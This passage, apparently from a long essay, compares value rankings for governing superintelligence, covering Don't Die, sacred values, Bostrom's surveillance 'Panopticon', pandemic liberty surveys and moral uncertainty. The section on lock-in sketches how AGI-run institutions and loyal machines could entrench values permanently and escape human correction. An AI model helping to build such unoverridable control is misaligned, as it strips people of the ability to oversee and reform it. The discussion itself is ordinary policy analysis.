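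A movement meant to get humanity through the arrival of superintelligence also needs to grow fast, but successful religions have mostly grown slowly. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that the early church grew by about 40% a decade. Bryan Johnson has 8 million followers on social media, according to Mills's *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70* (2026). If all of them joined tomorrow and the movement then grew at Stark's rate, it would have about 11 million members in ten years, by which time, on Johnson's view, the most dangerous period may be over.

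Durability would matter more afterwards. Ord's existential security requires people to keep the risk of catastrophe low for a very long time, and a religion might help them stay careful after everyone who remembered the danger had died. (If everybody stopped dying, of course, there would be plenty of people left to remember.)

In 2025 Johnson told Jessica Hamzelou of MIT Technology Review that he was "playing with the idea that the body is God", according to BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever*. He said he was also trying out weekly groups of eight to twelve people. Religion Watch's *On/File* compares the groups to Alcoholics Anonymous. Their meetings are to include opening rituals, mantras and a part where people apologise to their bodies for harming them.

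Groups like these may well help people look after themselves. Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri (2020) reviewed 27 studies of Alcoholics Anonymous and similar programmes, and estimated that 42% of participants would be completely abstinent after a year, compared with 35% of people who received other treatments. Someone who wants to give up eating at midnight could probably use similar support.

Marcus points out that it is much less clear how the meetings would protect anyone from AI. Members might eventually vote for stricter safety laws or persuade friends who work at AI companies to be more careful, but apologising to their bodies for eating cake doesn't teach them anything about which laws to support.

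### What strict rules did for communes

Nineteenth-century Americans founded many communes, whose members shared work and often property. Each member had a reason to leave the work to others. According to the *costly signalling theory* of religion, demanding rules help solve this problem. Someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to give up alcohol and outside friends to get them, so people who obey such rules can trust one another more.

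Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory on historical records of 83 communes. They counted the rituals and restrictions each commune imposed, such as bans on alcohol, tobacco or meat, rules about clothing, and limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these demands tended to last longer, but secular communes with more of them did not.

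Religious communes also lasted longer in general. In an earlier study of 200 communes, published in 2000, Richard Sosis found that the religious ones survived for about 25 years on average and the secular ones for about six. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones.

One explanation is that members can't easily test a sacred rule. Nobody can show that God doesn't want them to give up coffee. But a secular commune has to give a practical reason for a ban, and people drop the ban when the reason looks weak. Johnson's rules are mostly secular, because he justifies them with measurements of his body. For example, Cleave reports that Johnson received monthly transfusions of his teenage son's blood plasma and stopped after six months because he had detected no benefit. Stopping was right for an experimenter, but the theory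 suggests that rules people can test and abandon won't hold a community together for long.

Many of Don't Die's rules are also poor signals of commitment to other people, because even a completely selfish person would go to bed early if they expected it to lengthen their life.

The commune records can't prove that religion or strict rules caused the difference. Several of the longest-lasting religious communes consisted of German immigrants who shared a language and had often known one another before they arrived, which would have helped them stay together anyway. A group can also last without succeeding. The Shakers have survived in America for 250 years, but they forbid sex and now have only a handful of members. A Don't Die group could likewise meet every week for decades without making AI any safer.

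### When an offer of money makes things worse

Sacred values change how people react to a trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues told people about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million to save a five-year-old boy or use the money for the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, people thought better of him for taking his time.

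Tetlock calls a choice between a sacred value and an ordinary one a *taboo trade-off*, and a choice between two sacred values a *tragic trade-off*. Only the tragic trade-off seems to deserve careful thought.

The same decision about AI can look like a trade of lives for money or of lives for lives. In the invented case of the AI that cures disease, a minister who says that a five-year wait would cost the country several trillion dollars seems to be putting a price on human lives. If she says instead that 40 in every 1,000 people would die of disease during the wait, she is comparing lives with lives, and the public may listen. Yet the money matters too, partly because it would pay for hospitals and food, and people who refused to discuss it would still be making the trade without checking whether it was a good one.

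For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges and colleagues showed possible peace deals to about 600 Jewish settlers and more than 1,000 Palestinians, many of them refugees. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added money or other material benefits. Participants who saw what they would give up as sacred reacted to these versions with more anger and more support for violence. But they were less hostile when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

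Suppose an AI company offered every household $40,000 a year if the public accepted a 5% risk of extinction. People who merely ranked survival highly might ask for better terms, while people who held it sacred might be angrier than if the company had offered nothing. That anger could be useful, since it would make the public hard to buy. But it would also get in the way of good offers, such as a government's promise to compensate the sick for a delay. A supporter of delay might do better to begin by admitting publicly that some patients will die waiting. (Land disputes are a long way from AI policy, so the experiment is only weak support for this advice.)

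People who hold life sacred can still disagree about which policy protects it. Andreessen and someone who fears a reckless AI launch could each see the other as a killer, although both want fewer people to die.

Most people don't treat their own survival as sacred, since they risk it to drive to concerts or earn higher pay in dangerous jobs. A society could treat only one or two prohibitions as sacred, such as a ban on secretly gambling with everyone's life, and otherwise weigh survival against other values. Such a ban would keep much of the firmness that a religion can give without forbidding people to think about trade-offs.

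### Whether all faiths could accept it

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with different religions can live fairly under the same laws. He proposed *public reason*, the idea that citizens deciding basic political questions should offer one another reasons that people of other faiths could reasonably accept. A senator who wants to stop an AI project because it offends God gives a reason only some believers share. If she says the project could kill everyone's children, an atheist can take her argument seriously too. Rawls later allowed politicians to use religious arguments, provided they also give public reasons in due course.

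Humanity's survival passes this test without a religious argument. Rawls lists "the ordered reproduction of political society over time" among the values that citizens can appeal to, along with due respect for human life. So a government can justify spending money to prevent extinction without declaring existence the highest virtue.

Johnson thinks Don't Die can bring the faiths together because "Every religion has been trying to offer a solution" to death (quoted in Prindle Institute, 2024). But the solutions conflict. In Christianity, people reach eternal life by passing through death. The Buddha taught that craving for continued existence is one of the causes of suffering, and Buddhists hope to escape the cycle of rebirth. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions even when they may die without one.

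All these believers would still object if a company killed them with a badly designed AI. Their agreement on this is enough to justify strict rules for AI developers, but not a law forcing a Jehovah's Witness to accept a blood transfusion.

Several Christian critics reject Don't Die. *Bryan Johnson Can’t Biohack His Way to Eternal Life*, from the evangelical broadcaster CBN, argues that treating existence as the highest virtue conflicts with Scripture and depends on the belief that nothing follows death. Jesus says in the Gospels that whoever wants to save their life will lose it. The American Spectator's *Don’t Drink the Kool-Aid* accuses Johnson of selling salvation. Stevenson quotes Pope Leo calling the transhumanist promise to abolish death a "mirage".

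Johnson says people can join without leaving their own religions, but the idea that the body is God makes this difficult. Saint Paul called the body a temple of the Holy Spirit, which makes it a place where God lives rather than a god. For Jews the problem may be worse, because worshipping the body sounds very much like idolatry, which their law forbids even to save a life. Johnson was only trying out the idea and could drop it, which would make the rest easier for other faiths to accept but also much less of a religion.

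### Who gets to speak for the future

Johnson sells products to people who want to live longer. In 2024 these included $343 packets of pills and powders and an olive oil he jokingly named "Snake Oil", according to the Prindle Institute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes an event where visitors could take his company's tests, including a blood test for microplastics, and he told VIP guests about the new religion one evening. He told Mills that he has "very complicated emotions about this business" because he started it to help people, not to make money, but needs a company to deliver that help.

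Johnson profits when people become more afraid of death, and a customer who regards her life as sacred may feel it would be wrong to haggle over the price of a treatment. This doesn't refute his argument, and churches need money too. In Johnson's favour, he told Weiss that the most powerful drug is sleep, which costs nothing. If Don't Die ever warned its members against something his companies sell, that would be a useful sign of his independence.

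He also claims authority from the imagined judgment of future people, which nobody can check. In a March 2025 post, which the magazine Dazed reproduces, he describes imagining himself among people from the 25th century. It seemed obvious to him that they would say Don't Die was how humanity "saved itself and merged with AI". Thiel's Antichrist would presumably also claim to know the future.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine by the literary scholar O'Sullivan, criticises this sort of prophecy. It focuses on AI executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who warn that superintelligence could destroy humanity even as they race to build it. O'Sullivan argues that the warnings make them look indispensable and make public debate seem like a luxury. He also argues that when executives call the technology inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should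 build it. Meanwhile, in his view, governments neglect the harm that AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs.

O'Sullivan is right that a person can gain power by predicting a disaster, and that "inevitable" often describes something people have chosen to do. But an executive's motives don't show whether the danger is real. O'Sullivan also points out that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. This was a fair reason for doubt, but it is a weak one now that AI is speeding up AI research.

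His objection only partly applies to Johnson. Johnson isn't building a superintelligence, and he tells people they can influence their future, starting with when they go to bed. But he also calls the spread of his ideology inevitable and speaks for humanity without having asked people whether they agree.

O'Sullivan's proposals include citizens' assemblies with real authority and a rule that developers must show that a system is safe before releasing it. People who put humanity's survival first could support both, especially the second. They would disagree with him if an assembly voted to accept a risk they thought far too high, because he would want the public's decision to stand.

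## What each ranking would mean for government and law

A citizens' assembly of the kind O'Sullivan wants would include people who rank values very differently but still have to agree on laws. They could start with the aims that Bostrom and colleagues think deserve more weight in an age of superintelligence, whatever a person's values are. This method is called a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point, like a weather chart showing wind. People with different values start at different points, and the arrows show which way each of them should move. The method is useful only if many of the arrows point the same way.

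Bostrom and colleagues propose twelve aims in four groups:

- *Efficiency* covers rapid progress, AI safety, orderly change, and the ability to take drastic worldwide measures if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe.
- *Allocation* covers a share of the benefits for everyone, a little money for any cause to which people object only because of its cost, and protection against sudden shifts in wealth and power.
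- *Population* covers preventing cruelty to digital minds and controlling how fast anyone can create new ones.
- *Process* covers wise and technically competent leaders, fast decisions, and a willingness to change old rules.

Advanced AI should make a socialist, a libertarian and a selfish investor all favour sharing its benefits with everyone more strongly than they did before, even if the socialist still wants far more sharing than the others. The socialist already supports it. The libertarian usually opposes redistribution but may also think that people who endanger others owe them something, in which case an AI company owes part of its gains to the people it puts at risk, wherever they live. The selfish investor can't be sure who will build superintelligence first, so an agreement to share the gains works like insurance.

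The compensation would have to come out of the gains. If a life is valued at $10 million, as it is in America, a 5% risk of death calls for $500,000 in compensation per person, or about $4 quadrillion for everyone alive. That is more than thirty times the world's annual output, so no company could pay it in advance. But it is about two-thirds of a year's output in an economy that has grown 50- to 75-fold. Bostrom and colleagues warn that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, when other people get most of the benefits, could discourage useful inventions. Andreessen would surely agree, since he thinks inventors already keep very little of the value they create.

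The method can't settle every dispute, because it lists both rapid progress and safety without assigning either a weight. Some of the changes it recommends also depart from familiar principles. People usually think a deal is fair if both sides agreed to it, but a future AI might be able to persuade almost anyone to agree to almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent might then count only if they had a capable AI adviser of their own. The public would need similar help before voting on whether to release a dangerous system, preferably from an adviser built by a different company.

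### Five decisions

The table compares the rankings on five decisions. "Stated" marks a position that at least one prominent supporter has taken, and the other entries are inferences from what supporters value. The physicist Aguirre (2025) makes the strongest stated case for a pause in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly every mental task.

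| What comes first | Pause frontier AI? | Surveillance against mass killing? | Public money for ageing research? | Share AI's gains? | Legal standing for AI minds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal survival | Briefly, if at all | Yes, if it saves lives overall | Yes, a great deal | Yes, starting with medicine | Nobody may kill them (stated) |
| Humanity's survival | Yes (stated) | A reason in favour, but no verdict (stated) | Little | Enough to prevent conflict | None that stops engineers switching them off |
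| Quality of the future | Yes, in about two years (stated) | Only if later generations can end it | Little | Yes, and share power too | Work out their rights carefully (stated) |
| Human dignity | Slower adoption and public debate (stated) | Only with independent checks and appeals | Yes, if the poor benefit too | Yes, including patents and data (stated) | None |
| Progress | No (stated) | No, if it slows research | Leave it mostly to companies | Markets already do it (stated) | None |
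| Liberty | No (stated) | No (stated) | Leave it mostly to private donors | No worldwide tax | Unclear |
| Successor minds | Until people know which AIs are conscious | Unclear | Little | Yes, with conscious AIs too | Yes, if they are conscious |
| Meaning or leisure | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, so that people can live without jobs | Unclear |

Sharing the gains from AI has the widest support, although its supporters disagree about who should do it. Money for ageing research divides people who care mainly about those now alive from people who care mainly about the distant future. A government that put humanity's survival first would probably spend the money on vaccines and alignment research instead.

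The last column raises problems that no existing law was written to solve. If an AI had a vote, it could make a million copies of itself the week before an election. Bostrom and colleagues see three possible responses. A democracy could refuse equal votes to some minds even if they are just like people, limit the creation of new voters, or let whoever can afford the most copies win. One version of the first response would split each voter's vote with any new minds they create, so the AI and its million copies would share one vote. Applied consistently, the rule would also make human parents share their votes with children born later, which few parents would accept.

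A ban on cruelty to AIs would be easier to adopt than a right to life, because engineers could still switch off a dangerous system. Training an AI can involve creating and discarding huge numbers of versions of it, and if any of them can suffer, nobody may notice. Leo XIV thinks AIs feel nothing, but a government that agreed with him could still adopt the ban as a precaution with few drawbacks, in case he is wrong.

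### The hardest case for putting survival first

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a physicist discovering in 1933 how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Someone would eventually have published the secret, and people acting out of a grudge or mere curiosity would have destroyed one city after another.

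The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom describes the present situation as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features:

1. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve their most serious shared problems.
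3. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Milder remedies don't go far enough in the worst cases. If one person can destroy a city, persuading half of all potential attackers to change their minds still leaves the other half able to do so. Bostrom guesses that this would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. He concludes that a general defence needs extremely effective *preventive policing* within countries and strong *global governance* between them.

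He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. Officers in "patriot monitoring stations" then question the wearer or send a drone. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance would stop any country from opting out. A state that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates. The same governance could slow a race to superintelligence, in which the leading developer might otherwise have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival overtake it.

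The policing could hurt many innocent people. Bostrom supposes that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, there would be 8,300 plotters worldwide and 830,000 innocent prisoners. A government that only counted lives might think this worthwhile, since a single explosion could kill more people than that. Leo XIV would see it as a clear case of sacrificing some people for the sake of others.

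Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, and that the reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He doesn't recommend the Panopticon, and he leaves the overall verdict to others. He grants that surveillance could protect dictators and make everyone afraid to say anything unusual. He also grants that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, which is what Thiel fears. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

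The case for the Panopticon depends on whether a society puts people now alive or humanity's long-term future first. Losing 15% of humanity would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, so people who care most about those now alive have a strong reason to prevent it. But the survivors could rebuild, whereas a permanent world tyranny could ruin the whole future. Someone who follows maxipok should therefore accept little risk of permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster from which humanity would recover. They would have good reason to accept more only if the black ball could cause extinction or equally lasting harm.

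Concern for personal survival can also count against caution. Bostrom notes that if the people someone cares about are dying of old age at a substantial rate, natural deaths may matter more than dangerous inventions. He calls this the "bleeding world hypothesis". A government that accepted this hypothesis would be reluctant to delay medical research because a discovery might help terrorists.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building the surveillance system, because the warning might come only days or hours ahead, and the superpowers failed to get rid of most nuclear weapons despite fearing them for decades. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use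 it.

He also lists narrower measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own machine, and laboratories that handle dangerous germs could check their staff's backgrounds. These steps wouldn't stop every black ball, but they would put far fewer people under surveillance. A government unsure about the hypothesis should probably start with them.

### What people gave up in the pandemic

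The best evidence on whether the public would accept such measures comes from *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023), which draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. One survey questioned about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries every week from March 2020 to January 2021. A more detailed one reached 13,352 people in seven countries in the spring of 2020. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis to protect society's health, and Alsan and colleagues counted anyone above 5 as willing.

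At the start of the pandemic, 77% were willing on average. The share was 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan. Willingness fell in the following months as people became less worried about their health.

Alsan and colleagues tested in two ways whether worry was the cause. They checked whether people's answers changed when deaths rose in their own region. Outside China, they also showed a random half of the people in the detailed survey how fast an epidemic can spread and overwhelm hospitals. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of a one-standard-deviation rise in worry about health.

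| Willing to | Rises in local deaths | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice their own rights | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| Relax privacy protections | 12.9 | 20.3 |
| Give up a free press | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 22.9 | 13.8 |

Respondents also said how many of every 100 COVID deaths a policy would have to prevent before they would support it. For tracking everyone's phone, people who hadn't seen the material said about 55. The same rise in worry lowered that number by about 14.

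The experiment's actual effects were smaller than the 16-point estimate suggests. The material raised worry by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so it made roughly two more people in every hundred willing to sacrifice their rights. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 31 points. But the two methods produced broadly similar results, which makes it more likely that fear reduces support for civil liberties.

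People in the poorest quarter were 14 points less willing to give up rights than people in the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also much less willing than other South Koreans. Groups with more reason to fear a government's power seem to be more protective of their rights, so a majority vote for surveillance could hide strong opposition among the people it would affect most.

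Information can also make people less willing to give up liberties. *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Those who read how China and South Korea had restricted liberties to contain the virus became less willing to sacrifice their own. A government that described only the danger could therefore get a different answer from one that also explained the risk of abuse.

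Everybody could follow the COVID death toll in the news, and most people expected the restrictions to end. A danger from AI might cause no deaths until it was too late, and the surveillance used to guard against it might never end. The surveys suggest that many people would accept strict controls after a visible disaster, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people would accept them before one.

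### When values become permanent

Even popular controls could do lasting harm if nobody could remove them. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and that institutions run by AGI could pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Human regimes have never lasted that long, partly because rulers die, their successors want something else, officials misread old instructions, and subjects rebel. A digital mind need not age. Engineers can keep copies in many places and repair damaged ones from good ones. If officials disagreed in a thousand years about what the founders meant, they could ask a copy that had been there. And if loyal machines did the work of the police and the army, a rebellion would have little chance.

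Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, but that doesn't make it likely. A group would need enough power to keep rivals out, and its AI would have to keep doing what the group wanted. Success in AI safety could make lock-in easier, because an AI that reliably does what its makers want will also reliably enforce their rules.

Any ranking could become permanent in this way, but a government that put survival first would have an especially convenient excuse for resisting reform, because it could describe every proposed change as a risk to humanity. A government that put progress first might lock in its values by accident if it handed decisions to machines that nobody could later overrule.

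Alsan and colleagues recommend safeguards to ensure that restrictions end when a crisis does. The simplest is an *expiry date*, after which a law lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It repeatedly renewed some of these powers, which lapsed only in March 2020. Legislators can still renew a law without looking hard at whether the danger has passed.

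Courts can protect individuals in the meantime. A judge could free a student whom the Panopticon had mistaken for a bomb-maker if the judge could see the evidence and the government obeyed the ruling. Any machines that enforced the law would have to obey it too, and independent engineers would have to check that they did.

Governments can also prefer decisions they can reverse. They can end a pause in AI development next year, but they can't undo a launch that kills everyone. For someone who dies of cancer during the pause, though, the loss is also permanent. Giving AI minds the vote would be hard to reverse, because they could vote against losing it. A law against cruelty to them would be much easier to repeal, which is another reason to begin there.

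These safeguards can conflict with Ord's existential security. A ban on engineered plagues that needed renewal every two years might lapse while legislators were occupied with other issues. A sensible compromise would be to make the ban permanent and put expiry dates on the surveillance powers used to enforce it. A permanent ban would still fix one value for the future, but hardly anyone would want the freedom to release a plague.

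### Which values current policy puts first

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement lists extinction alongside losses of freedom, dignity and control, without ranking them. Someone who puts humanity's survival first can sign it because of the safety condition, and someone who puts dignity first can sign it because it requires public consent. They would disagree about lifting the ban only if one condition were met before the other.

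American policy documents give growth more prominence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) praises the president's record on innovation and cybersecurity. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026), from a meeting in North Carolina, opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. The order of topics in a document is only weak evidence of how a government would choose between them.

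On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it creates no legally binding rules.

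The accord's commitments show that the signatories want some protection against dangerous systems, but not how much delay they would accept to get it. So we can't tell from the commitments whether the signatories put safety or speed first.

Governments are far from the global governance that Bostrom describes. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration calling secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". In that sentence, at least, security is a means to other goods. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no concrete commitments. The American delegation rejected global governance at the summit in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S.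 Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). At a meeting in Geneva in July, the UN Secretary-General called for a global system of AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The United States and China have agreed on a narrower question. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a treaty, and the agreement doesn't cover other military uses of AI.

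Human control of AI is compatible with most of the rankings in the table. Leo XIV could support it for the sake of dignity, Bostrom for survival, and Andreessen because he wants machines to work for people. A dictator who controlled the AI himself could also support it.

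## How to assess a proposed ranking of values

Most of the rankings support human control of AI, but they differ on when to release a dangerous system. A government that has to decide needs a way to judge whether "survival first" is a better ranking than "dignity first". Philosophers and social scientists have several methods for this, and each helps with only part of the question.

### Fitting principles to judgements

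John Rawls described *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares their moral principles with their judgements about particular cases and changes one or the other until they fit. Suppose a woman believes that society should never trade lives for money. She also thinks it is acceptable for her country to build a railway tunnel, although a worker or two will probably die in a project of that size. She could decide that the tunnel is wrong, or weaken her principle so that it forbids only risks that people haven't agreed to take. If she changes the principle, she then tests it on other cases.

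Sometimes the judgement should change instead. Bostrom, for example, replies to the full-cup view by asking people to give up a feeling about how long a life should be.

The philosopher Norman Daniels argued in 1979 for a *wide* version, in which people also consider rival moral theories and the relevant facts. Otherwise someone could make a set of prejudices consistent and stop there.

Reflective equilibrium can show that a ranking conflicts with something its holder is more sure of. But two careful people can start from different judgements and end with different rankings. Consistent beliefs can also be wrong, since a slave-owner might have had very consistent views.

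### Forecasting values

Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), proposes a systematic study of how values could change. He identifies three kinds of change: people can add or drop a value, widen or narrow the circle of beings who matter, or rank values differently. Don't Die is a proposal to rank values differently, while giving AI minds rights would widen the circle.

Danaher suggests mapping the possible combinations of values, then using history, other cultures and experiments to find out what moves societies from one combination to another. He also recommends working in groups, because a single author tends to focus on one technology and one value and ignore the rest. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, recommends that researchers concentrate on comparing rival systems of values and where they disagree.

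In Danaher's own map, a society's values depend on whether it favours the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines. A society that mainly used technology to improve individuals would put their interests and self-reliance first, so Don't Die would probably rank high there. Danaher calls this informed speculation, and he wants to help people plan for several futures rather than predict one.

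Other researchers study how a single invention changes moral beliefs. Tsjalling Swierstra and others call this *techno-moral change*. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways it happens. The last column of the table applies them to an imagined drug that stops ageing.

| What the technology changes | Example | What a drug against ageing might do |
|---|---|---|
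| Options | Ventilators keep organs alive after the brain has died | Let people choose a much longer life |
| Costs of a decision | Contraception makes unwanted pregnancy less likely | Make a fatal accident cost centuries instead of decades |
| Relationships | The internet connects people who never meet | Let people know their descendants six generations on |
| Expectations | People with mobile phones have to explain why they can't be reached | Make people explain why they refuse the drug |
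| Power | Car buyers can compare prices online | Give whoever controls the supply power over everyone else |
| Perception | Ultrasound shows parents the fetus | Make ageing look like a disease |

The effects can be hard to predict. By one account, washing machines freed women to take jobs outside the home, but by another, they made people expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that the effects also depend on people's moral concepts, such as "brain death". If people came to say that someone had "survived" when only a digital copy of them was left, Don't Die would require something very different than it does now.

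Danaher and Sætra describe changes in what people believe is good, and leave open whether what is good changes too. So their work can't justify a ranking of values. But a forecast of such changes is still useful to a government, which should hesitate to build permanent institutions on values that people will probably drop within ten years.

### Acting while unsure which view is right

New technology can also leave people unsure which values apply, as van de Poel and co-authors argue from the history of the pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. Someone who is unsure may still have to act. For such cases, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising *expected choiceworthiness* in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A person scores each option according to every moral view they take seriously, multiplies each score by the probability that the view is right, and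 chooses the option with the highest total.

In the invented case of the AI that cures disease, suppose a strict survival-first policy means waiting ten years and a balanced one means waiting five. A minister is 50% confident that several values should be weighed together, 30% that humanity's survival should come first, and 20% that people now alive should come first. The scores are out of 100.

| Moral view | Probability | Strict policy | Balanced policy |
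|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh several values | 50% | 40 | 70 |
| Humanity's survival first | 30% | 90 | 40 |
| People now alive first | 20% | 40 | 60 |
| Expected score | | 55 | 59 |

The balanced policy wins narrowly if a point means the same in every view. But someone who puts humanity's survival first might object that far more is at stake in their view, because it includes everyone who could ever live. If their points count double, the strict policy wins by 82 to 71. Another approach gives each view equal influence by scoring the best option under that view 100 and the worst 0. The balanced policy then wins by 70 to 30.

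Nobody has found a generally accepted way to compare scores between moral views, and the choice of method can matter more than the probabilities given to those views. Waiting ten years instead of five lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is worth 100 trillion lives if 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future. It also leads to about 250 million more expected deaths among people now alive. If every life counts equally, waiting ten years would score higher even if the minister gave a probability of only 0.01% to a view that includes future people.

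Bostrom and Ord's *moral parliament* is meant to avoid this. The minister imagines a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. In a simple vote, the balanced policy would win by 70 seats to 30. But the 30 delegates who put humanity first could propose a compromise of waiting five years and then releasing the system only if independent tests show that the risk is low enough. Suppose the three views score this compromise at 65, 75 and 55. Its expected score is then 66 with equal points, 88.5 if the survival view's points count double, and about 78 if each view has equal influence. It beats both original policies on all three methods.

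Bargaining won't always produce such a convenient option, and there is no agreed rule for what imaginary delegates would accept. The probabilities also measure the minister's own doubt, not the share of the public that holds each view.

### How bad people think extinction is

Reflective equilibrium starts from people's judgements about cases, so it helps to know what those judgements are. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's comparison on 1,251 people in Britain. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. People who chose the last two thought extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit did.

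Each participant saw one of five versions. One was about zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were told to remember the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it did not go extinct. Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans.

| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
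|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

In the plain version, most people seem to have thought mainly of the victims, and 80% of humanity is already a vast number of victims. The reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, perhaps by making people think harder or by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted.

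The last row counts against the claim that existence is the highest value. If people valued humanity's existence regardless of what it contained, a promise of happiness should have made little difference. The results fit much better with MacAskill's approach of multiplying survival by quality. They don't show that he is right, since the participants could all be mistaken.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly about priorities. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

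People in the first survey typically put the chance of extinction within a century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% for preventing extinction to deserve top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold by first asking about a danger to a single city of a million people. The median threshold among Americans fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more willing to move resources to preventing extinction. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either.

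A slogan can therefore win a majority in a survey even if people would not follow it when the list includes other things they want. But the sixth place doesn't prove that people value survival less than good schools. Some may think governments know how to improve a school but have little idea how to prevent extinction.

### Choosing without knowing your place

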